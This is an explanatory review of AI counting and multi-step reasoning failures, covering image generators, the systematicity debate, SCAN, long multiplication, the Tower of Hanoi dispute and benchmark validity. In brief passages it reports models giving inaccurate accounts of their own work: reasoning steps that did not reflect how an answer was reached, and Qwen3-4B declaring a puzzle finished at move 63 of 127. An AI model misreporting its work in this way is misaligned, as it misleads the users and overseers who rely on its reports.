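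This partly contradicts earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who generated 300,000 pictures from 100 samples of noise and found that each sample favoured certain numbers of objects, often regardless of the number requested. They concluded that the noise largely determines the count. But they had first trained their model on artificial pictures of counted objects, and they note that this made it depend more on the noise. In the unmodified Stable Diffusion model, the coarse part of the noise determines the layout, but much smaller details can change how many objects appear.

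The text encoder's output preserves at least some information about the size of large numbers. Yue and Vance trained a probe on part of that output, and it ordered pairs of large numbers correctly 89% of the time. The number word also influences the image early enough to affect the layout. When they replaced the word during only the first five of 40 steps, the count changed in 64% of cases, but only 46% of those changes were in the right direction.

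They then trained the model further on 1,653 of its own pictures, labelled with their counts. Judged by human counts, this was no more reliable at getting the model to draw more objects for larger numbers past ten than training on the same pictures with shuffled labels. The model trained on shuffled labels drew 33 to 36 objects for every request from 12 to 25, so it could draw many objects but had not learned how many to draw for each number word.

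### Objects that merge

One reason for pictures with too few objects is that two of them can end up in the same place. Wadhwa and colleagues model this by supposing that a picture has M places and that each of n objects lands in one of them at random. Objects that land in the same place merge into one. The average number lost is

n − M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ)

which is roughly n(n − 1)/(2M) when M is much larger than n. The probability that no objects merge is

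(1 − 1/M) × (1 − 2/M) × … × (1 − (n − 1)/M)

For 13 eggs and 100 places, the average loss is about 0.75 eggs, and there is a 44% chance that none merge. Doubling the number of eggs to 26 raises the average loss to 3.0, about four times as much, because the number of pairs that could merge grows roughly with the square of the number of eggs.

The 44% falls within Wang's range of 30% to 50%, but this means little, because 100 is a convenient value for M and nobody has measured how many places a model has. The formula also can't explain pictures with too many eggs, since merging can only reduce the number. A model that draws 15 or 16 eggs must be making another kind of mistake, such as drawing enough eggs to fill a familiar box.

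The formula also does not easily explain Stable Diffusion's results. In Yue and Vance's test, the median picture contained 6.5 objects when the prompt asked for 12, which would require M to be only about 8. Yet the same model can draw 30 objects when given a suitable layout. Without one, it may draw them too large to fit, but then the main question is why the number in the prompt doesn't change the layout.

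### More training pictures

Zhao and colleagues tested whether larger models and more examples would solve the problem. They trained three models with 2.5 to 12 billion weights on 1,000 to 500,000 artificial pictures of 1 to 50 objects. Training on 1,000 pictures reduced FLUX.1-dev's average error from 13.8 objects to 4.3, but using 500,000 didn't reduce it further. No model was exactly right more than 23% of the time. The researchers suggest that the limit is inherent to diffusion models.

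That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. The researchers adjusted existing models for only 10,000 steps of 64 pictures each, so the models saw the largest collection little more than once. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch to draw one to ten spheres. With 2,000 pictures, the models were almost always right because they had memorized the examples. Accuracy fell sharply with 10,000 or 50,000 pictures, because the models could no longer memorize them all but had not learned the general task. Accuracy recovered with 100,000.

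In the middle range, accuracy peaked early in training and then declined, first for the larger numbers, even as the training error kept falling. The training error measures how well the network predicts the whole noisy picture, so it can fall while the network gets worse at keeping objects separate. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern when the researchers trained it further on 1,500 more realistic pictures.

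These experiments also bear on the egg-box explanation. In one version, small numbers were much more common than large ones, as they are in real captions. With 100,000 pictures, this imbalance made little difference. Restricting the spheres to fixed regions of the picture greatly improved accuracy with every amount of data. So rare numbers are probably less of an obstacle than the many possible arrangements of objects, at least when the model sees enough examples of each number.

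Like the network that took glimpses of letters, these models could not go beyond the numbers they had learned. They also had trouble combining familiar numbers and colours in new ways. The more combinations the researchers left out of training, the worse the models did on them, typically drawing one sphere too many or too few.

### Supplying the layout

The news reports recommended describing the layout in words, such as rows of five, four and four eggs. This may help with some tools. Across the nine systems in NumBench, prompts for a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.31 for a natural scene and 0.32 for a random arrangement. But describing the layout hardly helps Stable Diffusion 3.5. Yue and Vance found that prompts such as "twelve cribs arranged in three rows of four" gave the exact number at most 6.9% of the time.

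Giving the model the layout itself works much better. They did this as follows:

1. The model draws two to four objects, and a program cuts one of them out.
2. The program pastes the requested number of copies into a grid.
3. It mixes the grid with noise, using about 9% grid and 91% noise.
4. The model runs the last 31 of its 40 steps from this mixture, with the ordinary prompt.

People found the exact number in 59% of the resulting pictures, compared with 4% when the model had only the words. When a detector counted the objects for a wider set of numbers, accuracy rose from 9% to 63% for 12 and from 1% to 34% for 13. The model also drew 17, 23 and 29 correctly less often than 20, which gives some support to Wang's point about prime numbers. But with words alone, it was right at most 1% of the time for every tested number from 13 to 30, prime or not.

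The layout largely overrides the number in the prompt. When the grid had one number of objects and the prompt asked for another, three models drew the requested number in at most 3.5% of pictures and usually kept the grid's number. But when the prompt named a different object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion repainted most of the grid as that object in 75% of pictures. The method also lowered image quality.

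Zhao and colleagues put the layout into the noise more simply, by marking out a box for each object and reducing the noise inside the boxes to a tenth of its strength, both in training and when generating pictures. On the artificial pictures of up to 50 objects, exact accuracy rose from 20.0% to 85.3%, and for more than 30 objects from 3.8% to 75.0%. Describing every object separately in the prompt raised exact accuracy only to 25.8%. The benefit was smaller for realistic pictures of two to six objects, where a related method raised accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3%.

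In both methods, a program has already counted out the copies or boxes, and the model only has to preserve their number. Li Bohan instead proposes counting at the end, when a separate vision model checks the finished picture and has mistakes corrected. If a tool draws 13 eggs correctly 40% of the time and the checker never errs, five independent attempts would produce at least one correct picture 92% of the time. At Stable Diffusion's 1%, getting a correct picture would take an average of 100 attempts.

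## Commands, long multiplication and puzzles: rules applied beyond the examples

Some errors may be specific to counting, such as those caused by a shortage of training pictures with 13 eggs. But translating simple commands, multiplying long numbers and moving the disks of a puzzle are like counting in that a short rule covers every case. If networks fail at these tasks in similar ways, the difficulty probably lies in applying rules rather than in counting.

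### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks are the wrong model of the mind. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. They call this property systematicity.
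2. It can't be a coincidence. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, but no native speaker is like that.
3. The best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts, combined by the same rules, and that each part means the same thing in both.
4. Connectionist models, as researchers called neural networks, don't work with such parts, and nothing stops a network from representing one thought but not the other.
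5. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where it represents the world.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network of neurons could implement a mind that works with structured symbols, much as a chip runs a program. *Systematicity redux* explains the dilemma this creates for connectionists: if networks can't explain systematicity, they are an inadequate theory of the mind, but if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not an alternative to that language.

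Some connectionists replied with models that were meant to be systematic without containing a symbol system. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several from after 1988 and notes that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Others denied that implementing a symbol system would count against a network theory.

The argument implies only that being a network does not guarantee systematic behavior. A network could still behave systematically, but it could also have gaps that people don't. Claude Sonnet 5 has such a gap, since it counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

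### Translating commands

Almost thirty years later, Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into an experiment. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command has exactly one translation into a sequence of actions, for example:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" means doing the action three times. Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network on some of the commands and tested them on others. The table shows the best design's accuracy in each test.

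| Commands kept for the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" by itself | 1.2% |

The first result is real generalization, since the networks had never seen those commands. One design was right about 93% of the time after training on only 4% of the commands. But the new commands mostly rearranged pieces the networks had seen in training.

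On longer sequences, the networks failed partly because they ended their output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the output to have the right length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

The difference between the results for "turn left" and "jump" reflects how the networks saw each action in training. LTURN also appears in the translations of commands such as "walk left", so they saw it in many contexts, but they saw JUMP only as the translation of "jump". Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on other such commands to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. Even the success with "turn left" was inconsistent, since one network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

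*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. Lake and Baroni themselves conceded that a network may have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, which English speakers already know. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up study avoided this problem by rearranging only familiar words. The networks did considerably better, but the researchers still concluded that they had not learned the rules. Convolutional networks also did better than recurrent ones, though their errors were not systematic.

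### Practice on many small grammars

Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 that a network might discover general rules if it practised in many environments with similar rules. They tested this idea with a standard network design in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). In each round of training, the network received a few examples from a small new grammar and had to translate a new command. The words changed meaning from round to round, so the network couldn't rely on memorized meanings and had to infer them from the examples and combine them.

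Of the seven models Lake and Baroni compared, only this one was both systematic and flexible enough to match people. In a New York University news release, Devitt reports that it did as well as the human participants, and sometimes better, and that GPT-4 did worse than both. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

The obvious objection is that the training supplies the ability the network was supposed to lack. Each round rewards the network for treating a new word like the old ones, so it learns that habit from data and could have learned a different one. Even after this training, the network still failed SCAN's length test.

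People also practise combining words for years, so a network isn't a poor model of them just because it has to learn the habit. The 2023 result is good evidence that an ordinary network can behave systematically. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted to know why every speaker has this ability, and a network that has it only after the right training doesn't explain that.

### Long multiplication

Most people learn at school to multiply numbers of any length. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in early 2023 on multiplying numbers with one to five digits. Accuracy fell from near perfect on the smallest problems to about zero on the largest. With two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%.

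The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training on fully written-out solutions did not help with larger problems, and neither did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

Dziri and colleagues broke each calculation into its intermediate results to find out what the model had learned instead of the rule. They counted how often each fragment, meaning a result and everything it depends on, occurred in the training data. Fragments from problems the model solved occurred significantly more often than those from problems it got wrong. They concluded that the models match familiar fragments rather than apply a general method. However, this is a correlation, and common fragments might also be easier to calculate.

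Some digits of the answer can be right without the full calculation. Dziri and colleagues measured how much a part X of the problem reveals about a digit Y of the answer:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the digit, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left once X is known. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, so the measure equals 1 in that case. In 47 × 86, for example, 7 × 6 = 42, so the answer must end in 2. The models learned such shortcuts, including ones for the first digit and the rough size of the answer. An answer can therefore look nearly right even though the model has not carried out the multiplication.

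The written steps also did not always reliably show how a model got its answer. On problems with a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed steps that contained at least one mistake.

These scores are now out of date. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without any written reasoning, though frontier models still can't solve five-digit ones this way. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports that the best of ten existing models answered 217 of 220 problems correctly. The problems included sums of numbers with up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits.

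The Sketchpad system solved all 220 with a model of only 0.8 billion weights. At each step, the model receives three cells of the written calculation and returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 takes 56 such steps. Because each step depends on so little, the model has to get only a finite number of different steps right, however long the numbers are. A calculator also gives exact products, as long as the model copies the numbers into it correctly.

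A model can fail at long multiplication because one step is too large, even if it does the other steps well. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with about 10.6 million weights that multiplied single digits and placed the zeros correctly, and added two numbers almost perfectly. It scored 0% on long multiplication because the format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step.

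### The dispute over puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported similar failures in models that write out long reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested the models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

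A prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a short rule for each move. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1 identifies the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk goes round the pegs in the same direction every time it moves.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and soon fell to zero. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

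Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the failures to the test. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the limit was 64,000. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, though there were few trials.

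Lawsen also found that Shojaee and colleagues had mistakenly scored models as failing on unsolvable versions of another of the puzzles, River Crossing. In it, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a shared boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

In a revised version, they removed these cases and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They answered that the output limit can't explain the remaining failures, because with eight disks the first wrong move typically comes after about 40 of the 255 moves needed.

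Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, so no single answer was long. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version needs almost no planning, because one pair can take the others across a pair at a time, in 197 trips. The model did much worse with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

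The output limit therefore does not explain the collapse at eight disks, and the claim about larger River Crossing puzzles is wrong. The evidence for a fundamental barrier is weak because the same models could write a general solution as a program, although this ability is not conclusive because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in training data. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their limit of seven or eight disks is weak evidence about GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

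### Small errors over many steps

A solver that has learned the right rule can still fail if it must apply the rule many times. If each step is correct with probability p and mistakes are independent, the probability of getting t steps right is pᵗ. For 100 steps, this is 37% when each step is 99% accurate and 90% when each step is 99.9% accurate.

In the Tower of Hanoi, every added disk roughly doubles the number of moves and therefore roughly squares the probability of success.

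| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

A constant error rate of 1% per move would thus look like a sudden collapse at seven or eight disks. In counting identical items, by contrast, the length grows by one at a time, and accuracy still falls much too abruptly for independent errors to explain. Asking for a few Hanoi moves at a time would not prevent the collapse, because all 255 moves for eight disks still have to be right.

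However, the errors do not fit a constant rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. When Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model can also miscalculate without randomness.

Checker Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, is harder to explain this way. Models collapsed at a size that needs only 24 moves, even when the prompt included the method. Success over 24 moves would fall to 5% only if the error rate were about 12% per move. The models therefore had trouble with the individual steps as well as with repeating them.

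The formula pᵗ also assumes that a mistake is final. Dziri and colleagues analysed what happens if the solver sometimes recovers. Let ε be the chance of a new error at each step, c the largest chance of returning from a wrong state to the right one, and s(n) the probability of being right after n steps. Then

s(n) ≤ (1 − ε) × s(n − 1) + c × (1 − s(n − 1))

If ε is 1% and c is 9%, this limit levels off at 90% instead of falling to zero. Dziri and colleagues expected recovery to be rare because it would depend on luck. A model that checks its work could recover much more often, so compounding errors alone don't prove that models must fail at long tasks.

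### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models execute a method when they don't have to find it themselves or recall any facts from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of a set of common words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

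All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed the first 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, although the task requires no extra knowledge. A good score on one step is therefore poor evidence that a model can complete a long task. If mistakes are independent, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake half the time from 69 to 693.

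However, the mistakes were not independent. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models, including the larger ones, made more mistakes later. With a fully correct record, the largest models were almost perfect even at turn 100. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Errors in the record can't explain the first mistake in a run, but they make recovery less likely after one.

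In the next experiment, models had to sum many words in a single turn, and their score was the largest number of words they could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle even four. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the errors were independent, these figures would mean about one mistake in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini.

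Sinha and colleagues argue that failures like those on Apple's puzzles come from errors in execution, not from an inability to reason. Their experiment shows that models can fail at execution alone, which would explain why supplying a method they already knew did not help with the Tower of Hanoi. It does not show that all the puzzle failures had this cause. A sum also gives the model more freedom than a puzzle, because the model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position before it.

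*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a model losing track of that position. Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves with seven disks, then put disk 5 on disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and reported at move 63 that it had finished, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

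## What a counting score says about a model's abilities

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how precisely mathematicians can estimate the frequency of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Yet language models at the time still miscounted rows of a few hundred letters, and Dai and Fan found that one recent Claude model, Claude Fable 5, loses count of identical items after 317.

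Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, had already mentioned machines that solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail on 1+1+1+1+1+1+1. A model can therefore be unreliable at simple steps even if it proves theorems, and its failure to count doesn't show that it can't reason.

### Theorems and simple steps

Much reasoning doesn't require exact counting, so a model's failure to count doesn't show that it can't reason. A proof in Lean refers to earlier results by name, so a model can look them up, whereas nothing in a row of identical letters marks how many the model has counted. Dai and Fan do not claim that poor counting prevents a model from carrying out long tasks.

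Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that Alpöge guided the work over several months, and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. That is a good reason not to give Claude all the credit for the reasoning. But 17 million lines is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, so Claude must have produced a huge number of valid steps.

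However, valid steps in a finished proof do not show that the model rarely makes mistakes. Lean accepts a proof only after a small program called the kernel has checked it. Lean (2026) lists several kernels that were written independently, so a bug in one can show up as a disagreement with another. The day after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative then declared "full confidence" in the proof.

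Suppose half of a model's attempts at a proof step are valid and a checker rejects the rest. The chance that 20 independent attempts at a step all fail is about one in a million. If the model can keep trying, it can therefore produce a long proof with no wrong steps, whereas half of its steps would be wrong without the checker.

A count is even easier to check than a proof, since one line of code can do it. But a chatbot that answers directly doesn't run that check, so the user gets its first attempt. Marcus adds that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but difficult in most other fields, which is another reason not to expect the same reliability elsewhere.

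### What a system knows and what it does

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. For example, a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, and borrows a method from research on infants and animals. Researchers find an obstacle that might be hiding a subject's knowledge, remove it and test again.

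Sometimes this reveals an ability. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one resting on a surface. Their poor hand control had hidden what they knew. In other cases the ability still fails to appear. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

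Counting tests on language models have had both outcomes. GPT-4o mini counted letters in short strings far more accurately when it received each letter as a separate token and wrote a running count, so the original format had hidden much of its ability. But when counting rows of identical items, the typical model gained nothing from written reasoning. This looks more like Nim's case, though there may be another obstacle that nobody has removed.

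A model's probabilities can also reveal more than its answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that can't reply in the format a test requires may still give the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Counts that probes read from a network's internal state are harder to interpret, because information that the model can't turn into answers is at best part of an ability. Probes often found the true number when a model gave a wrong one, but in one model an attempt to fix the errors spoiled more answers than it corrected.

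Firestone also recommends testing people under the same limits as the machine. Adults who had to say "the" at every key press could no longer count silently, so they estimated instead. A model that must answer immediately is therefore more like a person who only glances at a row of items than one who can point at each item.

*Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Most disagreements about counting are about which conditions are appropriate. For example, a model that can run code on the original text may count thousands of identical items, while the median without tools is 50.

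### The horse that tapped the right number

A correct answer can be misleading too. In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for answering questions, including arithmetic problems, by tapping a hoof the right number of times. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, many observers suspected the trainer was giving Hans the answers. But Hans also answered correctly when the trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine.

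The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907. Hans, the horse, failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Questioners unintentionally changed their expression when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping. Pfungst couldn't suppress these signs even when he tried. Sending the trainer away had ruled out fraud but hadn't removed the cue, because the other questioners knew the answers too.

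Language models can pick up cues from their training data or from the prompt. A control like Pfungst's changes the question so that following the cue gives the wrong answer. When asked how many r's are in the misspelling "strawberrry", which has four, GPT-4o answered three, the well-known answer for the correct spelling. A small Qwen model gave the right count for ten apples but still answered 10 when a banana replaced one of them. Neither model's correct answer to the original question was therefore good evidence that it had counted.

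Mitchell describes a broader test of whether models get right answers for the wrong reasons. Three reasoning models and a group of people tried to solve puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms a grid of coloured squares, and then stated the rule. When people produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. When given the puzzles as pictures, the models also sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they misjudged details such as the size of the grid.

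Researchers tend to check whether a model passed a test without having the ability, but not whether it failed despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) notes that psychologists use the distinction between performance and competence to question both people's successes and their failures, but that studies of language models almost always use it to question successes. A good counting test needs controls for both errors.

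### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well language model benchmarks meet this standard. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, they selected 445 that introduced a benchmark, and 29 experts reviewed them. They found that:

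- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of these definitions were contested.
- 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used nothing else.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- 16.0% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models.

On 46 papers that two people reviewed, the reviewers agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. But correcting errors of this size would be very unlikely to raise the 16% to a majority.

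Mathematics exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers. Calling such an exam a test of "mathematical reasoning" hides the restriction to easy numbers.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Different tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable (discriminant validity). Dai and Fan's measure of counting capacity does fairly well on the first check. The rankings of 16 models across eleven combinations of symbol and separator had an agreement of 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings.

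A counting score is a weaker measure of counting in general, because models that can judge the length of a uniform row often fail when the row also contains other symbols.

Dai and Fan hope to measure a broader ability they call task modeling, which means keeping a running summary that every step contributes to and no single token records. The correlation with METR's time horizon is some evidence that the score measures this ability, but they say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. So a low capacity is good evidence that a model will miscount identical items, weaker evidence about how it counts other things, and only a hint about its work as an agent.

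### When the score creates the jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Performance often seemed to stay near chance up to a certain model size and then rise sharply. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scoring can produce such jumps even when the models improve smoothly.

Suppose each model in a series estimates a count of 100 objects twice as precisely as the one before, with errors that follow a bell curve.

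| Model | Standard deviation of its estimates | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 8 | 5% |
| 3 | 4 | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 38% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 7 | 0.25 | 95% |

The spread halves from each model to the next, but exact accuracy barely moves at first and then rises steeply. If passing the test only requires being right more often than wrong, models 1 to 5 fail and models 6 and 7 pass. Someone who saw only those results would think the sixth model had suddenly learned to count.

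*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replied that some jumps remain under smoother scores. It used two multiple-choice exams to test versions of language models saved during training. The scores included the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest). With four options, a model that gives each 25% scores 0.75, and a perfect model scores 0. Both scores, like accuracy, began to improve only when the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

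*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that both sides can be right about different tasks. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), smoother scores remove some jumps, but results can still fall into two separate groups when researchers repeat training from different random starts.

The argument also matters for the collapse in accuracy as a row gets longer. Dai and Fan cite it as their reason for fitting the limit to all the answers. This keeps one slip from deciding the result, but each answer is still scored as right or wrong. A better defence is that accuracy falls far too abruptly for ordinary estimation or accumulating slips to explain, even when they are also scored as right or wrong.

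Whether a model's counting appears to collapse depends on the scoring method. Gemini 3.7 Flash fails under exact matching once its answers start to come out 100 too low, but a test of the last digit alone showed no collapse, since an error of 100 leaves that digit unchanged. Partial credit doesn't solve this problem, because relative error can favour a model that draws 16 objects however many are requested.

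### How many correct answers are enough

A model that counts 100 rows without a mistake may still have an error rate of 3%. With independent errors, such a model would get all 100 right with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians conventionally exclude only error rates that would make the result less likely than that. After n correct answers and no errors, the highest rate e that remains possible is given by

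(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to e = 3/n when n is large.

| Correct answers, no errors | Highest error rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Supporting a claim of 99.9% accuracy takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 if the model makes one mistake. Such high accuracy matters in long tasks, where small errors add up.

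The trials must also be a fair sample of the cases the claim covers. Testing a model on 3,000 rows of ten items doesn't show how well it counts rows of 90, and asking the same question 3,000 times mainly measures whether the model repeats its answer. Dai and Fan ask once at each length, which is enough to locate a limit but not to establish high reliability below it.

How questions are chosen can bias a test in the other direction. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 235 questions from students who looked for problems that are easy for people but that leading models failed in late 2025. No model tested scored above 60% at counting objects in pictures. This shows that the weakness exists, but questions chosen because models failed them can't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

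The automatic grader agreed with people on 96.6% of the text answers they checked. That is good enough to tell apart models that score 60% and 80%, but grading errors of about 3% would hide the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Average accuracy also conceals how the failures are distributed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents five times on each task and measured consistency as the average of

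(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of successful runs on a task. Suppose one agent always solves eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two. Another solves every task in four runs out of five. Both are 80% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second only 0.36. A user can learn which tasks to keep from the first agent. The second will succeed five times in a row on any given task only 33% of the time.

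The study also measured whether agents cope with rephrased instructions and technical faults, whether their stated confidence matches their results, and how much harm their mistakes cause. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially across these releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on the assistant tasks.

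Many models handled technical faults well but did worse when only the wording of a request changed, much as a model can lose count when the separator changes. Stated confidence became more accurate on average, but on the assistant tasks it became no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In customer service, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

The sample is small because only 26 customer service tasks remained after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. The overall score also depends on how Rabanser and colleagues weighted its parts. But the repeated runs alone show that agents often fail at tasks they completed in another run.

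### What a sound claim has to state

"Claude can count to 179" is nearly useless as a claim. A better version is that in a 2026 test without tools or written reasoning, Claude Opus 5 gave the exact number of a's, separated by commas, more often than not in rows of up to 179, and that a single scan like this can be off by 20% to 30%. Each detail can change the result:

- The range matters because a perfect record at small numbers says little about larger ones. In one test, all nine models could count up to four dots almost perfectly, but they differed enormously with larger numbers.
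- The format includes the symbols, the separators and the form of the answer. Changing only the separator can cut a model's capacity by more than three quarters.
- Tools can replace the skill being tested. The claim should say whether the model could run code, and whether the code read the original input or the model's copy of it.
- The reasoning budget can help or hurt. It greatly raised DeepSeek V3.2's capacity but roughly halved that of Gemma 4 26B.
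- The exact model version is necessary because a newer version sometimes loses count much sooner than the one before it, as Claude Opus 4.7 did.
- The date shows which version a product was using, and whether the question was already famous. "Strawberry" stopped being a good test once its answer was all over the internet.

A claim of reliability also needs the number of trials, the number of errors and the rule for scoring them.

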